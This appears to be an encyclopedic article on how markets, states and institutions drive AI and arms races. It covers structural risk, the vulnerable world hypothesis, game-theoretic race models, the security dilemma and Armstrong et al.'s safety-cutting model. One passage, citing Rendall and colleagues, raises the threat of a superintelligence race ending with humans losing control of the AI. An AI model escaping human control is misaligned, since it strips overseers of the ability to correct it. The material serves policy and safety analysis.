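# Institutional malfunction as a source of AI risk: how economic, political and technological institutions drive races in weapons and unsafe technologies

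## How failing institutions could make AI dangerous

Institutional malfunction is one of several explanations of why advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause great harm. On this account, the danger comes partly from the technology and partly from the markets, governments, armed forces and laboratories around it, which reward speed and cannot hold every competitor to a safe pace. A company that stops to test a model may lose customers to one that does not, and a government that restrains its own companies may give a rival state an advantage. People on all sides can therefore continue even when they see the risk clearly.

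In *AI Governance*, an overview of how societies might steer AI, the political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that wherever people can trade something they value for a competitive edge, competition pushes them to make the trade. Economists have long reasoned this way about pollution, and political scientists about weapons. Dafoe applies the reasoning to AI. His main example is safety, but he thinks competition also threatens privacy, equality and sustainability.

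The argument holds only if hurried development makes disaster more likely and at least some competitors would go slower if they could count on the others to do the same. People who reject the argument usually reject one of these premises. It does not depend on executives being greedy or on a high probability of catastrophe.

### Institutions, externalities and races

An institution here means a lasting set of rules and organisations that shapes what people, firms or states have reason to do. Markets, treaty bodies and weapons laboratories are all examples. In *Institutions*, the economist Douglass North (1991) defined them slightly more narrowly, as "the humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic and social interaction". These constraints range from constitutions and property rights to taboos and codes of conduct.

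North also explained why people need institutions. Cooperation is easy when a few parties deal with each other repeatedly and know how the others behaved before, but it is hard to sustain among many strangers or when everyone knows which interaction will be the last. Effective institutions help by making cooperation more rewarding or defection less rewarding. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, are few and interact often, which should help them cooperate. But a developer who believes that the first company past some threshold wins permanently expects a final round of competition, and North's reasoning suggests that this belief alone would make cooperation harder.

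An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who had no part in deciding on it. Pollution is the textbook case. *Externalities*, Thomas Helbling's primer for the International Monetary Fund, explains that a polluting firm counts its own costs but not its neighbours' medical bills, so it produces more than it would if it had to pay for everything. A laboratory that took a one-in-a-hundred chance of a worldwide disaster would create the same kind of externality for far more people, but the disaster would also harm its own staff and owners. This is a shared disaster risk, which one party's recklessness creates for everybody, including its rivals. Because the reckless party is also exposed, even a selfish competitor has some reason to be careful.

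A coordination failure is an outcome that is worse for everyone than another available one, and that persists because no party can safely change course alone. Ali Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper, diagnoses severe cases by five conditions:

- several actors decide independently;
- each faces a choice that can harm the others;
- defecting pays better whatever the others do;
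- everyone would be better off if all held back;
- something stands in the way of enforcement.

Dasdan argues that AI development fits this pattern when the payoffs meet its conditions, and on his index the governance of transformative AI scores worse than climate change, nuclear weapons or bank runs. The ranking is weak evidence because the scores are his own assessments on a scale he describes as heuristic. The condition most open to dispute is that defecting always gives the higher payoff, as the worked example below shows.

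A race is a contest in which being ahead matters so much that the parties sacrifice safety or other things they value for speed. Two firms working hard on similar products are racing in this sense only if they make such a sacrifice. Dafoe is wary of calling AI competition an "arms race" because most of the rivalry he saw between states was over supply chains, industrial capacity and prestige, and less of it was over weapons.

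### Three ways to malfunction

Sometimes the institution needed to solve a problem does not exist. Greenhouse gases harm the whole world, yet Helbling notes that few mechanisms can make emitters pay for the damage. The countries that adopted the Paris climate accord in 2015 agreed on national targets without any means of enforcing them.

In other cases, the institution exists but fails at its purpose. Auditors are supposed to catch false accounts, but according to Dafoe, the accounting firm Andersen colluded with its client, the energy company Enron, to misrepresent Enron's finances.

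The remaining kind of malfunction is harder to see because no institution has broken down. A competitive market supplies cheap goods, as intended, but the factories that make them also cover a town in smoke. No rule forbids the smoke, and no official is responsible for preventing it.

Real cases mix these problems. The smoky town has a working market but no pollution law, so its trouble could fairly be described either way. The distinction is still useful because the repairs differ. Someone has to build an absent institution, reform a corrupt one, or change what a working one rewards. In AI, investors moving money to the fastest developer would be an example of a working market that rewards speed. A company safety board that approved a release it should have stopped would be failing at its purpose. No existing body could bind American and Chinese developers to the same limits.

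Markets can also reward safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that consumers often pay more for safe products and less for unsafe ones. This incentive is strongest when the buyer would suffer the harm and can judge the risk, as with a car. A chatbot subscriber has much less reason to pay extra for a slightly lower chance of a disaster that would affect everyone.

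### Accident, misuse and structure

Structural risk is harm that arises from the way technology shapes, and is shaped by, the incentives around it. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) added it to accident risk and misuse risk, which cover most explanations of AI danger. Accident risk is harm from systems that behave in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse risk is harm from people who use AI unethically, such as someone who fakes a video to disrupt an election. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought these two categories left out a great deal because they cover only the last step before the harm.

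Their test is to imagine changing one person. If a more careful engineer or a less malicious user would have removed most of the danger, then "accident" or "misuse" describes it well enough. If the danger would have stayed about the same, the cause lies in the situation. They compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what triggered the slide.

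Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main case is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Early commentary blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. It is hard to tell from one crash how much this pressure was to blame, since a different engineer might have refused to switch the brake off. Zwetsloot and Dafoe claim only that the incentives raised the risk.

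In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's other example, the technology worked as intended. On one prominent reading of the outbreak of the First World War, Europe's railways helped cause the war because interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, so the case illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove it.

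The structural view points to remedies that change incentives. Regulators and courts can make cutting corners less profitable for every carmaker, whereas better engineering would not have removed the pressure on Uber's engineers. Incentives are much harder to change between states, because no accepted authority stands above them. The lack of such an authority also produces the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure.

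More recent classifications include similar causes under other names. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and warns that the categories overlap. Its "malfunctions" are failures of AI systems, not of institutions, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call them accidents. Its systemic risks arise from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy. Structural risk is broader because it also includes the pressures on the people who build the systems before deployment.

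### The semi-anarchic default condition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) puts the argument from missing institutions in its most general form. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has by then moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

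That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, least of all where vital national security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary, with many actors pursuing money, power or status and a few willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

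Which feature matters depends on the technology. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, the few people who want destruction could cause it. A race between powerful states could end in catastrophe without such people. Bostrom illustrates this best with a variation on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and further calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom supposes that the calculations had instead left a 1 per cent chance of ending all life, and that settling the matter would have taken another ten years. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler would not. Bostrom thinks they might have gone ahead with the test, even though nobody wanted a catastrophe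 or had made a mistake in the physics. He names AI among the technologies that could put states in a similar position.

Bostrom regards whether the hypothesis is true as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. The remedy makes many readers uneasy, because general protection would require effective global governance and, against weapons that individuals could build, something close to universal surveillance. Bostrom concedes that such powers could protect a despotic regime from rebellion or make a bad world government permanent, and he does not say whether the benefits outweigh these risks. An institution strong enough to stop every race can also malfunction, and it would have no competitor to correct it.

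The blogger Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) gave an earlier, popular version of the idea. It uses Moloch, a devouring god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, as a name for the process by which people build a world that none of them wants. In what Alexander calls a "multipolar trap", competitors can gain an edge by sacrificing something they value. Those who do so prosper, and the others drop out. Before long the survivors are level again, and the thing they valued is gone. Alexander imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who disobeys or fails to enforce the rules. Every citizen hates the system, but it lasts because anyone who stops alone is killed.

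Alexander explains why life is not already like this. Resources are sometimes plentiful, bodies have limits, firms and politicians have to please customers and voters, and people coordinate through laws and customs. He fears that technology will gradually remove all of these protections except coordination. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, finds him too pessimistic and suggests that decency would win if people were 95 per cent selfish rather than the 100 per cent he assumes. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* offers some evidence for each side. He argues that farming spread because it fed larger populations, who won fights over land, even though early farmers were sicker and worse nourished than foragers, and no one chose that result. But he also observes that many countries today restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which he thinks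 makes them less competitive. This suggests that competitive pressure leaves some room for choice, at least for a while.

### A game between two developers

A simple example shows how the incentive to race depends on the size of the danger. Two developers each choose to slow down or to race. If both slow down, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. If either developer races, both risk a disaster and receive their payoffs only with probability *p*, the chance that no disaster happens.

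| One developer's expected payoff | Both slow | It races alone | It slows, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No danger (*p* = 1) | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| *p* = 0.9 | 3 | 3.6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| *p* = 0.6 | 3 | 2.4 | 0 | 1.2 |

At *p* = 0.9, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing yields 3.6 instead of 3 if the rival slows, and 1.8 instead of 0 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides race and get 1.8 each when they would get 3 each if both slowed.

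At *p* = 0.6, racing against a rival who has slowed is worth only 2.4, less than the 3 from slowing as well, so neither developer now gains by breaking a mutual slowdown. But if the rival races, racing is still worth 1.2 and slowing 0, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. In the example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, two hunters can catch a deer only together, and each is tempted to settle for a hare in case the other has already done so.

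The switch comes at *p* = 0.75, where racing alone is worth exactly 3. Below that point, a developer's best choice depends on whether it expects its rival to slow. At *p* = 0.6, slowing is better only if the developer thinks the chance that its rival will slow is above two in three. At *p* = 0.5, that threshold falls to one in two.

The outcome depends on what each developer believes about *p*, and they may disagree. Suppose one believes *p* is 0.9 and the other 0.6. The optimist races whatever the other does. The pessimist, knowing this, races too, because racing is worth 1.2 to it and slowing down alone is worth nothing. One confident developer is therefore enough to start a race that the other thinks is reckless. When both believe *p* is 0.9, a little concern for each other would not prevent a race. If each valued its rival's payoff at a twentieth of its own, mutual slowing would be worth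 3.15, still less than the 3.6 from racing while the rival slows. The weight would have to reach a fifth to close that gap. Concern for the public, who would also suffer in a disaster, might do more.

Writers on AI disagree about which game best describes an AI race, and the dispute is over payoffs that nobody has measured. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, rests on the belief that states face a prisoner's dilemma. It rejects that belief, arguing that racing raises several risks at once and makes the opponent more likely to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly argues that, given the dangers of a contest for superintelligence, two states would each prefer to hold back as long as the other did. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, uses both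 kinds of game, treating races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), on AI that builds better AI, models a race whose outcome also depends on whether a second racer adds to the danger. If the racers' risks add up, a moderate risk produces a prisoner's dilemma, and a high risk makes going ahead a bad idea even for a purely selfish player. If they do not add up, the same high risk produces a stag hunt. The two-developer game above assumes that a second racer adds no danger and that the slower party gets nothing. Suppose instead that the party left behind gets 1 before the risk is counted, and that each racer separately multiplies the chance of survival by *p*. At *p* = 0.4, joining a race is then worth 0.32 and staying out is worth 0.4, so the race collapses on its own. Formal models of AI races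 vary many other such details.

The two games require different kinds of agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma at *p* = 0.9, a promise to slow down would not hold even between parties who believe each other, because each would gain by breaking it. An agreement therefore has to change the payoffs. A penalty for racing of more than 0.6 would make a mutual slowdown stable, and one of more than 1.8 would make slowing the better choice even against a rival who raced. In the assurance game, or stag hunt, a mutual slowdown is already stable, but each side needs to see that the other has slowed. Inspections, shared information and a record of kept promises can show this without punishment. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* concludes that the stag hunt is easier to solve, since whatever solves a prisoner's dilemma will also solve a stag hunt. Good evidence about the danger also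 helps, because a developer who moves from *p* = 0.9 to *p* = 0.6 no longer wants to race when its rival slows down.

### The competitors in December 2026

The AI race involves several companies and two governments. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest publicly available models and have stronger ones they have not released. Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Alibaba, are some months behind, but Chinese developers make the best models whose weights (the numbers that define a trained system) anyone can download. The American and Chinese governments regulate their own companies and compete with each other. American law could in principle hold the three leading companies to a common pace, but it has far less power over their Chinese competitors.

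## Theory: why states arm themselves into greater danger

Two governments can end up in an arms race even if neither wants to attack the other. Political scientists explain this with the security dilemma, most of which they worked out during the Cold War, long before anyone applied it to AI.

### How the security dilemma works

Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, argued that the problem arises wherever groups live side by side with no higher organisation over them. Each group worries that another will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power to protect itself. This makes its neighbours less secure, and they prepare for the worst by gathering power of their own. The first group is then less safe than it had hoped, and the cycle repeats.

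In ordinary life, people can usually protect themselves without threatening others. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, pointed out that a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms nobody except burglars. Before the First World War, however, Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a fleet of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. British leaders complained that Germany's new navy could only be a weapon against Britain. They often overlooked that the British fleet already threatened German colonies and trade, as the Germans knew well.

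Planners can also fail to notice that restraint is possible. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared the outcomes if Britain alone built, if Russia alone built, and if both built, and it recommended building. Jervis observes that it left out the case where neither built, which would have saved both countries the money.

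The security dilemma is worse when leaders do not recognize it. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, agreed with a senator that no country had reason to fear the NATO treaty unless it was planning aggression. A leader who believes this will take any objection to the treaty as proof of hostile intent. Such a leader will also see no drawback to extra weapons except their price, and will buy too many.

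### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Jervis uses two variables to explain why the dilemma is much more severe at some times than at others. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory or to protect one's own. This affects how much states spend on arms and whether they have reason to strike first. If a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attack with less than a dollar of defence, each response is smaller than the build-up that provoked it, and the race levels off. If striking first brings a large advantage, a crisis can turn into a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

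Until the fighting starts, beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage matter more than which one actually does. Bismarck's wars had been quick and decisive, so most European leaders before 1914 thought attack had the advantage. They spent heavily on arms, recruited allies in advance and planned to mobilise first. Then trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that if the armies had known this beforehand, they would have rushed for their own trenches rather than enemy territory.

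The other variable is whether a state can tell its rival's defensive weapons from offensive ones. Forts, for example, can keep an army out but cannot be used to invade. If such weapons are enough, states can protect themselves without threatening their neighbours, and a state that buys offensive weapons instead gives warning that it plans to attack. Many weapons are harder to classify. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, although they seem purely defensive.

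The two variables together give four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals cannot tell attack from defence** | Arms races are likely and crises easily become wars. Europe before 1914 came close to this. | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states can usually find policies that suit them all. Most of history looks like this. |
| **Rivals can tell attack from defence** | States can arm without alarming each other, but aggression may still pay. | States are safest here, and aggressors reveal themselves early. |

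Jervis treats nuclear weapons as equivalent to an advantage for defence. No defence can stop a large nuclear attack, but the attacker would be destroyed in return. This holds only while each side's weapons can survive a first strike. Missiles on submarines are the most likely to survive one. They also cannot easily destroy the other side's submarines, so neither side has a military need to match the other's numbers.

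### Where AI might fall

Experts disagree about whether AI will favour attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets out the arguments. AI might help attackers to design biological weapons. It might also find the submarines and mobile launchers on which nuclear retaliation depends, or make possible a missile defence that lets nothing through, and either would undo the arrangement that Jervis found reassuring. Sceptics reply that countermeasures could defeat these methods and that spies could soon erase any lead. *Deception and Detection* (2026) argues that AI strengthens cyber defence more than cyber attack. These claims concern different weapons and could all be true, so AI as a whole may have no single balance between attack and defence. A government that wrongly fears a disarming first strike may still be quick to shoot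 in a crisis.

The outlook is worse on the other variable. An AI system that finds weaknesses in software can help to repair them or to exploit them. Rendall and colleagues add that AI capabilities can't be counted like planes or missiles and that tests of them are imprecise, so two governments may disagree about which is ahead. Intentions are also hard to judge. In Jervis's account, governments were most alarmed when a rival built transport facilities with no commercial value, because only a military purpose could explain them. Large data centres nearly always have commercial uses, so rivals would learn little about a government's intentions from even an enormous building programme.

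AI therefore seems to belong in the top row of the table, but it is unclear which column it belongs in. Some writers want developers to concentrate on forms of AI that help defenders, which would move AI towards the safer column. Rendall and colleagues think this may be more feasible than restricting capabilities, but say more research is needed on whether and how it can be done.

### Richardson's equations

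Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and meteorologist, wrote one of the first mathematical models of an arms race in 1919. If *x* and *y* are the amounts that two states spend on arms, then:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is the rate at which a state changes its spending. The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, while *a* and *b* measure how strongly its own spending holds it back, because weapons are expensive and taxpayers object. The constants *g* and *h* represent grievances or ambitions that would lead a state to arm even against an unarmed rival, or goodwill if they are negative.

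Spending stops changing when both right-hand sides equal zero. Solving the two equations together gives the balance point:

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl)

The states return to this point after a disturbance if each round of reactions is smaller than the last. If the first state spends one extra unit, the level at which the second state settles rises by *l/b*, which in turn raises the first state's level by *k/a* times as much, or *kl/ab*. The disturbance dies away if this is less than one. The race is therefore stable when restraint outweighs reaction, that is, when *ab* > *kl*.

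The formal derivation gives the same answer. Deviations from the balance point change over time as e^(λt), where λ is a root of λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. Both roots are real, with sum −(a + b) and product ab − kl, so both are negative and every deviation fades when ab > kl. If ab < kl, one root is positive and deviations grow.

Now take two identical states with a = b = 1 and g = h = 10. Each would spend 10 if it ignored the other. If they react with equal strength, they settle at 10/(1 − k), provided *k* is below one. Starting from nothing, and measuring time in years, each spends:

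| Reaction (*k* = *l*) | After 2 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 | 20 | 20 | Settles at 20 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 63 | 86 | Settles at 100 |
| 1.1 | 22 | 172 | 639 | Grows without limit |

At 0.9, nine-tenths of the final spending is a reaction to the other side. After two years, the race that will level off at 100 looks much like the one that will never level off, so the early figures give little warning of which race is under way.

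Goodwill does not always prevent a race. If *k* and *l* stay at 1.1 but *g* and *h* change to −10, so that both states would rather disarm, the balance point is now an unstable 100 each. Two equally armed states will disarm if they start below 100 and race if they start above it, even though their attitudes are the same in both cases.

When defence is cheap, a state can answer its rival's build-up with a smaller one, which keeps *k* and *l* low. When leaders believe attack has the advantage, both coefficients rise, and Jervis thought this was why Richardson's theory fitted the years before 1914 well. But as Fearon (2011) points out in *Arming and Arms Races*, Richardson's states react automatically and never choose how much to arm or whether to attack.

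Scholars also disagree about how real states react. Wohlstetter (1974) compared the American defence secretary's forecasts of Soviet deployments with what the Soviet Union later built. The real number was above the middle of the forecast range in 49 of 51 cases, and above the top in 42. This is strong evidence against regular overestimation in those forecasts. A common account of the Cold War had held that American planners regularly overestimated Soviet forces and then built too much in response. The comparison does not measure how large *k* was, since a government can react strongly to a threat that it underestimates.

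### The commitment problem

Two states may fail to agree on an arms limit that would benefit both, because neither can make a promise that the other has reason to trust. In the two-developer game, when the danger was low, a developer could gain by breaking a promise to slow down. States' intentions can also change, and as Jervis says, even leaders who sincerely want peace cannot bind their successors.

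In Fearon's own model, two equal states decide in each period whether to build one unit of arms and then whether to attack. Arms accumulate, and an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least *m* times as many as the defender, so a higher *m* means a stronger defence. Building arms is costly, so both states would be better off if neither had any and neither could acquire them.

Suppose *m* is 1.5, and that the states are patient and value conquest enough to attack whenever they can win. An agreement to have one unit each would fail, because a state that secretly built a second would outnumber its rival by two to one. A limit of two each would also fail, since three against two is exactly enough to win. At three each, one more unit gives a ratio of only four to three, which is too small to win. Both states therefore build three units and stop. They remain at peace, but they have paid for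 weapons they would not have needed if they could have made a binding promise not to arm.

The stable level is the smallest whole number greater than 1/(*m* − 1), so each state needs one unit when *m* is 3 and eleven when *m* is 1.1. The level also rises with the amount a state can build before its rival notices, so good inspections let both sides feel safe with fewer weapons. Inspections cannot stop a government from changing its mind, but Jervis thought they could provide enough warning to make cooperation easier. He also recommended dividing a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats.

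AI could make commitment harder. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let developers eventually build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would weaken any agreement based on controlling chips. A decisive lead would create a deeper problem, because nobody could hold the leading state to a promise not to exploit superintelligence against its rivals.

States have sometimes started preventive wars because they feared a rival would gain this kind of advantage. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States doing so over AI today, because both have nuclear weapons and many policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think the risk would be greater if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also mention that advanced AI could help monitor agreements and allow states to make binding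 commitments.

### The realist objection

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power and the lack of a world government, object that arming is often the correct response to a dangerous rival. If they are right, an arms race is not necessarily a sign of malfunction. *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (Glaser, 2004) judges a build-up by whether it was the best available way for the state to protect its interests. If it was, the state was right to arm, even if the build-up provoked a war, because its other options were worse. Otherwise, the build-up was "suboptimal", and the race made the state less secure and war unnecessarily likely.

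A state that wants only security can pass this test when attack has the advantage, when the state is declining while a rival rises, or when a new technology is about to make its military superiority worthless. Some American officials could reasonably see AI as such a technology.

Glaser applied the test to the German naval and army build-ups before 1914, the Japanese and American navies between the wars, and the American nuclear arsenal in the Cold War. Thomas Pankratz, who reviewed the article in German for Austria's defence ministry, reports the surprising result that nearly all the states armed suboptimally. This favours the malfunction account, and pressures from inside states may explain some of the mistakes. But the result rests on one scholar's judgement, made decades later, of what each government should have done. Pankratz also doubts that contests between evenly matched great powers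 can guide policy in a world where power is less evenly distributed.

Rosato (2026) argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers are always in a security dilemma, that it almost always makes them compete, and that the structure of the international system explains their behaviour better than the balance of attack and defence does. If he is right, more defensive weapons would do little to calm a rivalry. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* disputes a different part of the older theory. In its model of two states, both do best when defence has a strong advantage, but they do worst at some intermediate balance between attack and defence, not when attack is strongest.

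The realist objection is fully convincing only when one state wants conquest. There may then be no limit that both states would prefer, and the other state is simply defending itself. If both states want only safety, and each arms because it cannot trust the other, neither has made a mistake. The result is still a coordination failure, because both would prefer a limit they could rely on and no institution exists to provide one.

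Even then, arming is justified only if it makes the state safer. The older theory mostly concerned weapons that their owners could control. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race to superintelligence could end with humans losing control of it. A government could therefore be right about its rival's hostility and still make its own country less safe by racing. The argument that the rival would build a dangerous system anyway justifies racing only if a second racer adds little to the danger, or if the country that stays ahead would use its lead to be careful.

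### Telling a hostile rival from a frightened one

Greedy and insecure rivals call for different policies. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) explains that the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it with military strength and clear resolve. An insecure state may see the same measures as a threat and arm further.

The size of a state's arsenal is a poor guide to whether it wants security or conquest. In one version of Fearon's model, a state that wants only security faces one that wants conquest, and the first is expected to arm more. It needs weapons to deter an attack, while the second gains nothing from an army it will not be able to use.

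A rival's response to restraint is more informative. NIPP (2021), a hawkish American think tank, argues that American restraint did not lead opponents to hold back and in some cases encouraged them to arm further. If so, the opponents were probably not acting from fear alone, although a frightened state might also have kept building if it was behind or expected the restraint to be temporary. Whether the rival stopped once it had caught up would be more revealing.

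The kind of weapons a state builds can also help others judge its intentions, though people often misread this evidence. In January 1939 Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Germany was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked what more weapons could be for. Nine years earlier, Japan's spokesman at a naval conference had reasoned in the same way about the United States, which wanted to limit Japan to 60 per cent of American strength in heavy cruisers when Japan asked for 70. Jervis warns that such conclusions are often wrong, because governments underestimate how threatening they look to others. He also describes how British leaders made the opposite mistake in the 1930s. Anxious not to repeat 1914, they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, and their policy helped to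 destroy Europe.

Rendall and colleagues see less secrecy and fewer technology controls in AI than in the nuclear arms race. They doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, but warn that it might start if it came to believe that the United States was racing. Their evidence is mostly about public behaviour, which could look the same if China had a secret programme. Offering China small limits that both sides could check would be a better test. A frightened government would have good reason to accept them, although an ambitious one might also accept the first few to gain time.

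## Theory: when competing AI developers cut safety

Economists and philosophers have gone beyond the two-developer game by building mathematical models of developers who can go faster by being less careful. They use these models to work out how much safety each developer gives up, what changes when developers know more about each other, and what happens if developers can respond to a rival that slows down. They disagree about whether the risk of a disaster that would hurt everyone is enough to make competitors hold back.

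### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability equal to the winning team's *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster, because the other teams never switch on an AI.

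A team receives 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At zero enmity, a team does not mind who wins, while at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, teams differ so much in capability that cutting safety seldom changes who wins, but when it is small, they are so similar that the least careful team usually wins.

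Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. All *n* teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. It also loses ε/*n*, because it might have won anyway and its victory is now less safe. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives

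s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Safety therefore falls as teams become more numerous or more hostile, and rises as skill becomes more important.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
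|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Extra teams nearly always add to the danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

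### Why knowing more can raise the risk

In every row of the table, the teams are safest when they know nothing. A team that does not know whether it is ahead cannot tell whether cutting safety would win it the race or only spoil a victory it would have had anyway.

If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams take precautions because they expect to win anyway, while weak teams take more risks. When everyone's capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*, the second team must accept a safety level just under *s* − Δ to overtake. Winning would be worth that same amount to it, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The second team gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. If the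 lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader takes only a fifth of full precautions and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

It is less clear whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge. In the table, public knowledge is safer when enmity is low and more dangerous when enmity is high and skill matters more.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the answer also depends on luck. In the original model the highest score always wins. They let the weaker of two states win sometimes, with odds that depend on a "decisiveness" parameter *m*. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two states' scores, the first wins with probability

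e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

When *m* = 0, chance alone decides the race. As *m* grows, the race becomes more decisive and the result approaches that of the original model. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because developers are tempted to cut safety only if doing so greatly improves their chance of winning.

Public information has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less hard, while those that discover they are close drop their precautions. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public information is more dangerous than private information, where each state knows only its own capability, only when *m* is above about 6. At that value, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins 65 per cent of the time, and one with a lead of 0.5 wins 95 per cent. The "curse of too much information", as Armstrong and colleagues call it, is therefore strongest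 when small leads decide the race. Knowing nothing is still never worse than having only private information, but real developers can hardly choose not to know their own capability.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests can cause one too, each state bears the whole burden of its own caution but gets only part of the resulting safety, so it takes less care. When both states matter equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, this lowers safety by up to 45 per cent.

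A wide gap between competitors can also be dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind holds off deploying unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this model a larger gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high.

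### A race in which safety also advances

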